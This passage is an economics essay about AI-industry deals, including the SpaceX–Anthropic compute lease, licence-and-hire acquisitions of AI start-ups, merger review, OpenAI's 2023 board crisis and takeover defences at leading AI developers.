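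Anthropic would pay SpaceX nearly $45 billion over the full term, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), but its firm commitment was much smaller. In June, SpaceX added to its prospectus that neither side could give notice in the first three months. With the 90-day notice period, Anthropic was committed for about half a year and had to pay at most $7.5 billion. Musk said the short term was SpaceX's idea, because "we might need the compute back at some point" (Malik, *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, 2026).

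By October the two companies had enlarged the deal and postponed the exit. Cape Fear Advisors compared SpaceX's final prospectus with the registration statement that Anthropic filed in October:

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, from December |
| Total if the deal runs its full term | About $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
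| First chance to give notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Earliest end | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |

### Did the chips go to the firm with more use for them?

Anthropic badly needed computers in the spring of 2026. Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth, but revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80 times in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. Anthropic had been limiting customers' use of its models, and it relaxed several of those limits on the day it announced the lease. An analyst at the data firm PitchBook told Axios that SpaceX's Colossus 1 had capacity that Grok's user base "never grew into". On this reading, the lease is a simple Coasean trade, in which a scarce input moved to a firm that could earn more with it.

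Another explanation is that Colossus 1 was a poor place to train Grok. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), Bloomberg reported in June that SpaceX had struggled to connect the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away. The network was ageing and the chips came from different generations. The investment bank Mirae Asset estimated that the site had about 150,000 H100 chips, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 of the much newer GB200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

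Mixing chips of different speeds slows training because thousands of chips work on each step together, and none can start the next step until all have finished. If a new chip needs one second and an old one needs two, every step takes two seconds and the new chip is idle half the time. Mixing matters much less for answering users' questions, called inference. A small group of chips can handle each question, so slow groups don't hold up fast ones. Anthropic wanted the computers mainly for inference.

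A report said xAI was getting only 11% of its GPUs' potential output, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google. Tom's Hardware blames the mix of chips, which seems too simple an explanation. The GB200s made up only about a tenth of the chips, so the site would have lost a modest part of its output even if they had spent most of their time waiting. Slow networks, immature software or a lack of work must explain most of the gap. Axios, which applies the 11% figure to all of xAI's chips, says it is unclear how much of the shortfall reflects weak demand.

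The two explanations are compatible, since in both cases the chips were worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX. But they differ on what SpaceX gave up. If the chips merely suited inference, SpaceX leased out an older site and kept its best computers for its own research. Musk described the deal in roughly these terms, saying he was content to lease Colossus 1 because training had already moved to Colossus 2.

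Later events support the simpler explanation. Anthropic also rented part of Colossus II, which SpaceX built with newer chips of a single generation, and the monthly bill had more than doubled by October. A mismatch at the older site cannot explain the additional lease or the higher bill. In November the New York Times reported that Musk had told staff SpaceX was falling behind in AI. Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*, quotes him as saying that "the only thing that matters for competitiveness is revenue per GPU, not benchmarks." In August, Musk had reportedly renamed an internal chat group "Sell compute because we can't compete". Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, reports that SpaceX also ended an AI tutoring programme and disbanded the team behind its image and video tools in September.

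Revenue per GPU measures private value, and does so incompletely even for SpaceX. Suppose a chip earns $3,850 a month in rent and would earn $2,000 running Grok. Renting it out brings SpaceX an extra $1,850 a month, but SpaceX loses overall if the tenant uses the chip to take more than that from Grok in sales. SpaceX may have decided that this risk was small, because Anthropic could have rented chips from somebody else, or it may have needed the cash urgently enough to accept the risk. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss of $2.5 billion in one quarter.

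Anthropic paid a large premium to get computing capacity quickly. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the company used $5.0 billion of short-term computing that cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. Its computing and infrastructure costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic doesn't name the suppliers, but SpaceX received about $5.0 billion that quarter from its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

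Some of the harm fell on people who had no part in the deal. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, notes that the gas turbines powering Colossus 1 at first ran without Clean Air Act permits or pollution controls, and that credible reports link the site to more hospital admissions. The rent gives SpaceX a reason to keep the site in use whether or not its neighbours benefit.

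### What Anthropic controls

Anthropic controls what the computers do for the length of the lease. It also keeps its weights and staff, and makes every decision about its models. SpaceX still owns the machines and decides who gets them when the lease ends.

Shortly after the announcement, Musk also wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim the computers if Anthropic's AI engaged in "actions that harm humanity". Willison assumed that Musk would decide whether this had happened, and called the claimed right a new supply risk for Anthropic. Harm to humanity would be an even vaguer contract condition than the arrival of AGI.

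But SpaceX hardly needs such a trigger. Once the initial period is over, it can end the lease on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked about the contract in May, SpaceX replied that either party could use this right "without adverse contractual consequences". A separate right to reclaim the computers would matter only if SpaceX could use it before January 2027 or with less than 90 days' notice, and neither company's published description of the terms mentions such a right. Musk's statement is therefore better understood as a warning about how SpaceX might use its ordinary right to end the lease.

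SpaceX's influence from that exit depends on how quickly Anthropic could replace the leased chips. Suppose the chips bring Anthropic $4 billion a month, it pays $3.1 billion a month for them, and replacing them would take six months. With three months' notice, Anthropic would go three months without the chips and lose $0.9 billion in profit each month, so it would pay up to $2.7 billion extra to keep the lease for those months. If it had six months' notice, or could replace the chips in three, it would lose no profit, and SpaceX would gain no influence by threatening to end the lease.

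Anthropic has other suppliers, including Amazon, which was due to provide nearly a gigawatt of new capacity by the end of 2026. But about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895 billion in long-term contract commitments can be terminated or depends on conditions such as a supplier's ability to raise money. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that nearly all of that $213.8 billion falls due after September 2027. SpaceX could give notice well before then. It might be able to demand a higher rent, though it could hardly dictate what Anthropic releases.

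SpaceX would also suffer if the lease ended, because its largest customer provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter. SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily rent the capacity to others because leading AI chips were so scarce. Among its other tenants, Google pays about $800 million a month, and the start-up Reflection AI agreed to pay $150 million (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). But Anthropic's $3.1 billion is more than three times what those two bring in together, and Google can also leave on 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026 (Cape Fear Advisors, *SpaceX, Adding It Up*). As long as each side would find it hard to replace the other, neither can make very large demands.

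### Hiring the team without buying the company

The Colossus lease took computers to the developer that needed them. A licence-and-hire deal usually takes researchers to a firm that already has the computers. It has four parts:

1. The large firm pays the start-up for a licence to its technology. The licence is normally non-exclusive, so the start-up can still use the technology and license it to others.
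2. The start-up's leaders resign and join the large firm, along with the researchers they want to bring. The large firm negotiates with each of them separately.
3. The start-up passes much of the licence fee on to its investors, who often get back at least what they put in.
4. The start-up carries on under new managers, with the remaining staff, the old customers and perhaps some of the cash.

The large firm could hire the researchers without buying a licence. The licence fee buys the right to use what they built at their old company, and it keeps that company's investors from suing. When Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, it reportedly paid about $620 million for a licence and another $30 million for Inflection to waive legal claims over the hiring.

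This structure also changes who gets paid. In a takeover for $650 million, the money goes to the shareholders, including any employees who own shares. In a licence-and-hire deal worth the same amount, the large firm might pay $350 million for the licence and $300 million in salaries and shares to the people it hires. Employees who aren't hired get nothing from the $300 million, and their shares are in a company without its founders. The large firm also avoids taking on the start-up's debts and lawsuits.

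The six best-known deals vary a good deal in what moved. Most of the sums come from press reports.

| Start-up and its business | Date | Large firm | Reported sum | What moved | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, chatbots | March 2024 | Microsoft | $650 million | Licence; two founders and most of about 70 staff | A company selling AI to businesses |
| Adept, AI agents | June 2024 | Amazon | $330 million | Licence; the chief executive, other founders and part of the team | A much smaller company |
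| Character.AI, chatbot characters | August 2024 | Google | $2.7 billion | Licence; two founders and about 30 others | The chatbot service and most of the staff |
| Scale AI, training data | June 2025 | Meta | $14.3 billion | 49% of the shares, without votes; the chief executive and a few colleagues | The data business and most of the staff |
| Windsurf, coding tools | July 2025 | Google | $2.4 billion | Licence; the chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 others | The product and most of the staff, which another start-up soon bought |
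| Groq, AI chips | December 2025 | Nvidia | $20 billion | Licence; the founder, the president and many engineers | A cloud service using Groq's chips |

The Scale AI deal differs from the others because Meta bought shares instead of a licence. The shares gave Meta cash-flow rights in Scale AI, and hiring the company's leader gave Meta control over that person's work.

### Did the people stay?

Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI in March 2024 and was still the company's AI chief in December 2026. The people Microsoft hired seem to have mattered more than the model it licensed. Microsoft kept relying on OpenAI for its main products, and Suleyman's group didn't release a preview of its first large model trained entirely in-house until August 2025. By the summer of 2026, Microsoft was trying to build its own leading models. The hires gave it a team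 that could reduce its dependence on OpenAI, but this took more than two years.

The Adept deal led to a product sooner, but Adept's leader also left sooner. David Luan, Adept's chief executive, set up a laboratory for AI agents at Amazon. In March 2025 the laboratory released Nova Act, a system that carries out tasks in a web browser, similar to what Adept had been trying to build. Luan left Amazon in early 2026, less than two years after arriving, but Amazon kept the laboratory and the product, so it still got something lasting from the deal.

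*Predictable Exodus*, a large study by the management scholar J. Daniel Kim, used US Census Bureau records that link workers to their employers to measure how often acquired staff leave. It compared people who joined a company because it had bought their start-up with similar people whom the same kind of buyer had hired in the ordinary way. About 33% of the acquired workers left within a year, against 12% of the ordinary hires. Of every 100 acquired workers, about 12 would probably have left anyway, so the takeover accounts for roughly 21 departures.

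Kim's explanation is that acquired workers, unlike ordinary hires, didn't choose their new employer. Acquired workers who seemed to prefer start-ups were the most likely to leave. Those who left were more likely to found companies than ordinary hires who left, and some of those companies competed with the buyer. Employment records can't fully separate resignations from dismissals, so the 21 extra departures can't all be counted as failures to keep people the buyer wanted.

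If Kim is right about the cause, licence-and-hire deals should keep people better than takeovers do, at least at first. Everyone who moves has accepted a job offer, and the large firm can write each contract to reward staying at the firm. People who would rather work at a start-up can remain with the old company. But founders have often chosen independence before, and they may do so again once they have received their new shares.

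If A's staff left at Kim's average rate of 33%, whether the project was still worth more to B than to A would depend on who left. The project is worth 60 to A, and to B it is worth 100 with A's whole team and 50 without it. If its value to B fell in proportion to the number of people who left, losing 33% of them would reduce it to about 84. But a few people may account for most of an AI research team's value, so the loss probably wouldn't be proportional. If the 33% included all of the most important researchers, the project could be worth less than 60 to B, and the sale would have moved it to a worse operator.

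### Why merger review may not apply

Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids a company to buy another's shares or assets if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". Regulators used to learn of many mergers only after the firms had combined, when it was hard to separate them. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 therefore requires the parties to most large deals to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days. The basic threshold for notification in 2026 is a deal value of $133.9 million. If either agency asks for more documents, the wait can last many months.

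All six deals were far above that threshold, but the filing rules apply to purchases of voting shares and assets. Hiring someone isn't buying an asset. An exclusive licence can count as one, because the seller gives up the right to use the technology, but a non-exclusive licence generally doesn't. The shares Meta bought in Scale AI were non-voting. A large firm can therefore get another firm's people and know-how, and the right to use its technology, without buying anything it clearly has to report.

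Regulators have some ways to respond. Under one filing rule, they must look past the form of a deal if the parties chose that form to avoid reporting it, and a firm that should have filed can be fined more than $50,000 a day. But the motive is hard to prove, since Microsoft, for example, could say that it wanted only Inflection's researchers. The Clayton Act also applies to deals that nobody has to report, so an agency can sue afterwards. It would have to persuade a court that a licence and a group of job offers amount to an acquisition. By then the researchers would have been working for the large firm for months or years, and no court can order them to go back.

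Britain has been more willing to treat these deals as mergers. In September 2024 its Competition and Markets Authority decided that Inflection's team and its know-how were enough of a business for Microsoft's deal to count as a merger. It then cleared the deal because it thought Inflection too weak a competitor for its loss to matter. Regulators can therefore review such deals as mergers without blocking them.

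American regulators have moved more slowly. The FTC began looking at the Microsoft and Amazon deals in 2024, and in 2025 the Justice Department was reportedly examining Google's deal with Character.AI. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was starting to look at whether companies were using such hires to escape merger review. The press has also reported an inquiry into Nvidia's deal with Groq. The two agencies' inquiry into collaboration between competitors is separate, because it concerns firms that keep competing after signing an agreement.

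### Better use of talent, or fewer rivals?

One argument for these deals is that they are faster than mergers. A lead in AI can disappear within weeks, so a researcher who waits a year for regulators to approve a merger may arrive too late to be of much use. Nvidia announced a chip based on Groq's technology within three months of their deal. Another argument is that some of the start-ups had little prospect of competing alone. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion but had no large business to pay for ever bigger training runs. Its researchers could do more at Microsoft, which had the computers and hundreds of millions of customers.

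A non-exclusive licence may do little to protect competition. The start-up keeps everything it licensed out, but it may not be able to do much with it. After its founders left for Google, Character.AI largely gave up training its own large models and built on other developers' open ones. It remained a business with millions of users, but it was no longer a possible source of a leading model.

High prices are hard to interpret because more than one motive can explain them. Investors valued Groq at $6.9 billion in September 2025, and three months later Nvidia reportedly agreed to pay $20 billion, almost three times as much. Nvidia may have expected to earn far more from the technology than Groq could, since it sells most of the world's AI chips. It may also have paid to keep a rival design from being developed independently or going to another large firm, the kind of pre-emptive purchase that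 Gilbert and Newbery described.

Whether a deal benefits the public depends largely on how likely the start-up was to become a serious competitor. Suppose the deal raises the value of the researchers' work by 10. In the textbook market used earlier, society loses 28 when a competitor is kept out, after counting the firms' extra profits. If the start-up had a 20% chance of becoming that competitor, the expected loss is 5.6, which is less than the gain. At 40%, the expected loss is 11.2 and the deal does net harm. The gain and the expected loss are equal at about 36%.

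On those figures, the British decision on Inflection looks reasonable. The Groq deal is more worrying, because Groq was already selling an alternative to the dominant firm's products, and customers had few others. Regulators can learn little about which deals are harmful from the terms of the licence. They would learn more from the plans, customers and fundraising prospects the start-up had before the large firm approached it. A merger filing would let them examine these before any staff moved.

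## Do takeovers move AI companies to better operators?

A licence-and-hire deal needs the consent of the start-up's leaders, but a takeover may not, because a bidder can buy a company from its shareholders and then replace the managers. In principle, a project can therefore move to a better operator even if the present one wants to stay in charge.

The law professor Henry Manne developed this idea in 1965, when economists explained mergers mainly by market power or lower production costs. *Mergers and the market for corporate control* (Manne, reprinted 2009) argues that control of a company is valuable apart from either of those gains, and that people trade it in a market of its own. If managers use a company's assets badly, its share price falls. An outsider who could use them better can then buy the shares cheaply, take over, and profit when the price recovers.

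A company might have a billion shares, each worth $60 under its present managers and $100 under a better operator. A bidder who bought them all at $80 would make $20 billion, and the old shareholders would gain as much. Fear of such a bid also gives managers a reason to work harder, which protects small shareholders who could never supervise them. McChesney (1999), in *Manne, Mergers, and the Market for Corporate Control*, points out that Manne never specified what the new managers would do better. Manne's theory requires only that the share price reflect how well the present managers are doing.

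Few AI developers have such a price. Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI unit are parts of much larger companies. If a unit makes up 10% of its parent's value and bad management halves the unit's value, the parent's shares fall by only 5%. A bidder would have to buy the whole parent to fix the problem. OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange, and Anthropic's began trading on one only in November 2026.

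### Why small shareholders hold out

Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, showed that a bid can fail even when the bidder would clearly run the company better. A bidder might offer $80 for shares that would be worth $100 under its control. Someone with a few hundred shares can't affect whether the offer succeeds, and will do better by keeping them if it does, so each shareholder prefers to let the others sell. Shareholders will sell only if offered $100, which leaves the bidder no profit to cover bankers' and lawyers' fees.

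Georgia's farmers could hold out because a buyer needed each one's land, whereas small shareholders hold out because the bidder can succeed without any particular one of them.

Several remedies reduce the price that the bidder has to offer or give it a profit from another source:

| Rule | Lowest offer that attracts sellers | Bidder's profit before fees |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | $100 | Nothing |
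| Bidder has already bought 5% of the shares at $60 | $100 | $2 billion |
| Charter lets a successful bidder take $15 a share from those who didn't sell | $85 | $15 billion |
| Successful bidder can force the rest to sell at the offer price | Just over $60 | Up to $40 billion |

Grossman and Hart favoured changes to the company's charter. These could, for example, give a successful bidder the right to buy some of the company's assets cheaply, at the expense of shareholders who refused to sell. But that right also helps bad bidders. Suppose a bidder would reduce the value of each share from $60 to $50, could take $15 of that $50 from shareholders who refuse to sell, and offers $45 a share. A shareholder who expects the others to sell will accept, because refusing would leave them with $35 a share.

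Forcing the remaining shareholders to sell at the same price avoids this. Holdouts get what everyone else gets, so nobody has a reason to accept less than the company is worth now. Amihud, Sundaram and Kahan proposed a mechanism for this that is close to American takeover law, which lets a bidder with a majority buy out the other shareholders.

Large shareholders also make bids easier. A fund with 15% of the shares knows that refusing to sell might make a bid fail, so it can't just leave the selling to others. An activist fund, which buys a smaller stake and presses the managers to change course, pays the full cost of its campaign but shares the benefit with every other shareholder. Burkart and Lee (2015), in *Hedge Fund Activism vs. Hostile Takeover Bids*, conclude that activists can still put a company in better hands by arranging its sale to another company.

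In a friendly merger, directors negotiate the terms and a shareholder vote binds everyone, so the holdout problem mostly disappears. It matters mainly for hostile bids, which the managers oppose. Hostile bids used to be common, and *Takeovers* (Burkart and Panunzi, 2006) cites a finding that almost a quarter of large American companies received one during the 1980s.

### What happened in other industries

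Manne's theory predicts that bidders will target badly run companies. The research that Burkart and Panunzi survey gives this only limited support. Targets are consistently smaller than other companies, but only some studies find that they performed worse before the bid.

In American takeovers, targets' shareholders gain 15% to 30% on average, while bidders' shareholders get between a 5% gain and a 5% loss. Together, the two groups usually gain 1% to 3%. The combined figure is small partly because bidders are usually larger. If a target worth 10 gains 20% and a bidder worth 100 loses 1%, their combined value rises from 110 to 111, which is less than 1%. A combined gain doesn't prove that the new operator is better, since it may come from higher prices or lower wages.

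A 2001 study by Vojislav Maksimovic and Gordon Phillips provides more direct evidence, using census data on American manufacturing plants from 1974 to 1992. About 4% of the plants changed owners in an average year, and close to 7% in the busiest years. Productive firms tended to buy plants and less productive ones tended to sell them. Productivity also tended to rise after a sale, especially when a firm sold single plants or divisions rather than the whole company. This is the best evidence for Manne's view.

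However, census data record a plant's sales in dollars, so a higher price can look like higher productivity. If a plant makes the same machines with the same workers but charges 10% more, its measured output can rise by 10%. Bruce Blonigen and Justin Pierce separated price from productivity in a 2016 study of American factories between 1997 and 2007. They compared plants before and after a merger with plants that hadn't changed owners. Markups, the ratio of price to the cost of making one more unit, rose by 15% to 50% after mergers, depending on the comparison. Blonigen and Pierce found little evidence of higher productivity at the plants, or of savings from moving work to better plants or cutting administration.

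The two studies cover different years and don't directly contradict each other. The earlier one shows that plants often went to firms that were already more productive. The later one suggests that buyers generally gained more from higher prices than from better operation. For AI, the first result gives some reason to expect benefits from the sale of a product line or a data centre, while the second is a reason for caution about mergers between whole developers.

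Bidders may also pay too much. Ulrike Malmendier, Enrico Moretti and Florian Peters (2018) studied contests between 1985 and 2012 in which at least two companies bid for the same American target. In close contests, the winner's and loser's shares had moved together for the previous three years, so the loser's later returns show roughly how the winner would have done without the deal. Over the three years after the contest, the losers outperformed the winners by 24%. This is strong evidence that winning was bad for the buyer's shareholders. It is weaker evidence about who ran the target better, because a buyer can improve a company and still pay more than the improvement is worth.

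In the worst case, the buyer closes the project. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma (2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects. When a company bought a project that overlapped with a drug it already sold or was developing, the project was 23.4% less likely to continue than one whose buyer had no overlapping drug. The gap was larger when the buyer had few rivals or its patents had many years left, which fits Gilbert and Newbery's theory better than the explanation that the dropped drugs were simply bad. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were "killer acquisitions", which the buyer made to stop a future competitor.

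Project closures are easy to see in the drug industry because companies must register trials. After buying a rival, an AI developer could stop work on the rival's best idea without any outsider noticing. But researchers who left could probably start again more easily than a drug team that had lost its patent.

### OpenAI in November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board tried to change who ran the company without a takeover bid. On November 17, the directors dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. OpenAI's investors had no right to replace the directors.

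The directors then needed another operator. According to press reports at the time, they asked Amodei to merge Anthropic with OpenAI and run the combined company, and he declined. Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, later testified in Musk's lawsuit that he wasn't sure which side had made the first approach. He said that he had opposed the merger, that other directors had been more favourable, and that the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

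A merger with Anthropic would have transferred control of OpenAI to another leading developer within days, without an auction. It might have put OpenAI under people the directors trusted more on safety. But the directors could not transfer the staff, who were much of what Anthropic would have gained.

Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and indicated that their colleagues could follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to its models, so hiring the researchers would have given it nearly every part of the project, and it would not have owed OpenAI's other investors anything for the researchers.

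Altman was back within five days, with a mostly new board. The staff had effectively chosen the operator. Many were loyal to Altman, but they also had a financial motive. They expected to sell some of their shares soon at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company fell apart.

The employees' choice is good evidence that the team would follow Altman, which is a real advantage in an operator. But it shows little about whether he was candid with the board, which was the directors' concern, because employees can prefer a chief executive who is not. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal had resulted from a loss of trust rather than from concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required it.

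The employees' letter also accused the directors of telling managers that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed could be "consistent with the mission". That position is defensible for a charity, because closing a project that does more harm than good is better than selling it to anyone. But in November 2023 the directors couldn't have ended the project by letting OpenAI collapse, because most of its staff would have carried on the same work at Microsoft, whose directors had no duty to put OpenAI's mission first.

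### The bid for the nonprofit

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars. He left its board in 2018, after the other founders turned down his proposal to attach it to Tesla. In February 2025 he, xAI and several investment firms offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of OpenAI. The directors unanimously rejected the offer, and the chairman, Bret Taylor, said OpenAI was not for sale.

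Musk's group offered a serious price for the nonprofit's part of OpenAI, equal to 62% of the $157 billion at which investors had valued the whole company four months earlier. But OpenAI was then negotiating a new investment at a much higher valuation, and the board did better financially by waiting. In October 2025 the nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, and the nonprofit also kept the right to appoint the directors.

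The failed bid may have helped OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI was planning to restructure so that the nonprofit would give up control in return for shares. A charity must get fair value for what it gives up, and after February 2025 anyone who thought the nonprofit was getting too little could point to the $97.4 billion bid. Nobody can tell how much difference this made, because OpenAI's valuation more than tripled over the same period.

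The $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI by Musk's group is harder to treat as a contest between operators. Musk's company xAI competed with OpenAI, so it stood to gain if the purchase merely slowed OpenAI down. His lawyers told a court that the group would withdraw the offer if OpenAI kept its assets in the charity, which suggests that he wanted to stop the restructuring at least as much as he wanted to run the company. Manne's theory also assumes that sellers care about the price, but OpenAI's directors couldn't keep the money and had a legal duty to the charity's mission. To accept, they would have had to believe that Musk's group would serve the mission better than they could, or that spending the money on other charitable work would serve it better than controlling OpenAI.

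Musk sued OpenAI's leaders, accusing them of abandoning the charitable purpose for which he had donated, and asked the court to undo the change. In May 2026 the court dismissed the case because he had filed it too late, so it didn't decide whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise, or whether a donor can use such a promise to take control away from a company's managers.

### SpaceX buys xAI and Cursor

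In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI with shares, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. Musk ran both companies before the deal and the combined company afterwards, so the takeover did not change who controlled xAI.

The deal did give xAI access to a much richer company's money. It also shows a danger of sales between firms with the same controller, who can set the price without competition from other bidders. xAI's shareholders received a fifth of the combined company. If xAI had really been worth only $150 billion, the combined company would have been worth $1.15 trillion. SpaceX's original shareholders would then have held 80% of it, worth $920 billion, and would have lost $80 billion to xAI's shareholders.

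SpaceX hasn't clearly been a better operator. Within months of the takeover, it was renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which could earn more with it.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, a popular coding tool, is closer to what Manne had in mind, because it brought a separately run business under a new controller. Cursor had many paying programmers but relied heavily on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had their own coding tools. SpaceX had plenty of computers but too few users. Each had something the other needed, and users and computers are longer-lasting advantages than a lead on a benchmark.

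The form of the deal was sensible too. In April 2026 SpaceX announced that it could buy Cursor later in the year for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work. Since not buying would still cost $10 billion, buying made sense if Cursor was worth more than the other $50 billion. The months of joint work also gave SpaceX time to find hidden problems before it bought. It is too early to judge whether Cursor's programmers are better served.

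### Why SpaceX and Tesla didn't merge

Musk then hoped to combine SpaceX with Tesla, the carmaker he also runs. The deal would have created a company worth about $3.5 trillion, according to *Elon Musk’s dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The talks ended on December 7, 2026. In filings quoted in ABC News' *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation* (2026), both companies blamed disagreement over price and other terms.

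Musk has more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX but only about a fifth at Tesla. Each board appointed a special committee to negotiate, and Musk sat on neither because of his conflict of interest. The merger also needed the support of a majority of all Tesla shares, including those whose owners didn't vote. If the owners of 30% of the shares hadn't voted, the merger would have needed more than 71% of the votes cast.

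Agreeing on a price was difficult because investors had already begun to count on the deal. Tesla's shares rose by nearly 14% after Musk confirmed the talks in October, while SpaceX's fell by about 6%. *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that investors and advisers expected Tesla's shareholders to demand a premium of around 20%. Added to the 14% rise, that premium would have put the price about 37% above Tesla's share price before the news.

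This resembles the holdout problem, since shareholders wanted to be paid in advance for gains the merger had yet to produce, but it differs because a majority vote would have bound them all. Agents for the two sellers disagreed about how to divide the gain, and perhaps about whether there was one. Tesla's shares fell by more than 11% in the morning after the announcement. SpaceX's rose by as much as 3.5% at first and then fell by about 2%. If the merger would only have transferred wealth from SpaceX's shareholders to Tesla's, SpaceX's shares should have gained when it collapsed. One morning's trading is too little to show that the merger would have made either company better run.

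The contrast with the xAI deal is more informative. Two independent committees ended talks on a deal that Musk, who controls one company and runs both, had publicly called a good idea. Tesla's shareholders would also have voted on any terms the committees agreed, and Musk has far too few votes to decide the outcome alone.

### Votes that a bidder cannot buy

A hostile bidder for one of the leading AI developers would face much greater obstacles than holdouts among small shareholders. At OpenAI, buying shares isn't enough to gain control, because the foundation appoints the directors. Shareholders can remove some directors by a two-thirds vote, but the foundation would choose the replacements. In October 2025 the foundation and Microsoft together had more than half of the shares, so nobody could reach two thirds without the support of at least one of them.

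Anthropic has two defences against a takeover. Lichtenberg notes that the company's filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale. If a bidder bought every share on the stock market, the co-founders would still outvote it with their single share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would still elect most of the directors.

The two layers differ in strength. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which will run the company only once enough founders have left. Before the listing, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, had found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and assumed that any such power was in the trust's unpublished agreement. While the founders stay, the trust is therefore a much better defence against an outside bidder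 than against the founders.

Anthropic also showed that it could raise large sums without giving up these defences. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share offering and a simultaneous private sale. Google bought about $10 billion of shares and the chip supplier Broadcom about $1 billion. A company short of money may have to accept a buyer it dislikes, but Anthropic is unlikely to be in that position soon. Suppliers that are also shareholders and lenders may still have influence over the company that doesn't depend on votes.

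Founders' extra votes are the most common defence against takeovers. Musk has about 45% of SpaceX's shares but more than 80% of its votes, so nobody can take SpaceX over without his agreement. *One Share/One Vote and the Market for Corporate Control* (Grossman and Hart, 1987) argues that the way a company divides votes and income among its shares affects both who can take control and what they must pay. Separating votes from income can even help a bidder who would make the company less valuable. Suppose a company is worth 100, its voting shares carry only 10% of its income, and a bidder who would reduce its value to 80 values running it at 5. If he bought the voting shares for 10, they would be worth 8 under his control, so he would lose 2 on the shares but still come out ahead.

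- If only those shares have votes, the bidder can offer 11 for shares that are worth 10 now. It gets income worth 8 and a pleasure worth 5, so it gains 2. The other shareholders lose 18.
- If every share has one vote, the bidder must buy at least half of the company for 50 or more. It would get income worth 40 and the same pleasure, so it doesn't bid.

There is little danger of a bad operator buying control of most AI companies, because the founders have the votes and want to keep them. The danger would become real if founders could sell their votes separately from their financial stake. The co-founders' special share in Anthropic carries no income, so a buyer would lose no income from it by running the company badly. The rules on who may hold that share are therefore as important as the number of votes it carries.

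Burkart and Panunzi describe a "break-through rule" that a European Commission expert group once proposed. It would have let anyone who owned 75% of a company's equity cancel its takeover defences, including extra votes. Governments opposed the rule and it never became compulsory. It would change nothing at SpaceX, because Musk's 45% stake keeps everybody else below 75%. At Anthropic, where the founders own roughly a tenth, it would let a rich enough bidder remove both the founders' and the trust's protections.

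### When should someone be able to refuse?

Whether that would be good depends on why the bidder values the company more. Suppose a developer spends $15 billion on safeguards that prevent $50 billion of harm to the public. A bidder with no better technology or management could cancel the safeguards, raise the company's value to its shareholders by $15 billion, and offer them part of the gain. Society would suffer a net loss of $35 billion. Manne's theory predicts a bid for the careful developer, because a bidder who looks only at the share price would consider it badly managed.

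Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued in 1988 that part of a takeover premium may be money the new owner expects to take from people who relied on the old managers. Managers often make informal promises to employees and suppliers, who invest effort because they trust those managers, and a new owner can break the promises. AI researchers who join a company because it promised to work carefully are in much the same position.

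Any manager can abuse this argument by claiming that low profits serve a higher purpose. A defence that blocks every bid also protects a developer that is careless and badly run. In the example of A and B, blocking B leaves society 20 better off if B would do 70 of harm. If B would do only 30 of harm, its control would be worth 70 to society, against 50 under A, so blocking it would leave society 20 worse off.

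Suppose good and bad bids are equally common. Accepting every bid then produces no average gain, and neither does blocking every bid. Trustees who judge each bid correctly 80% of the time produce an average net gain of 6 per bid, because the good bids they accept add an average of 8 and the bad ones they accept subtract an average of 2. A defence is therefore most useful when the people who control it can tell good bidders from bad ones and have no reason of their own to refuse.

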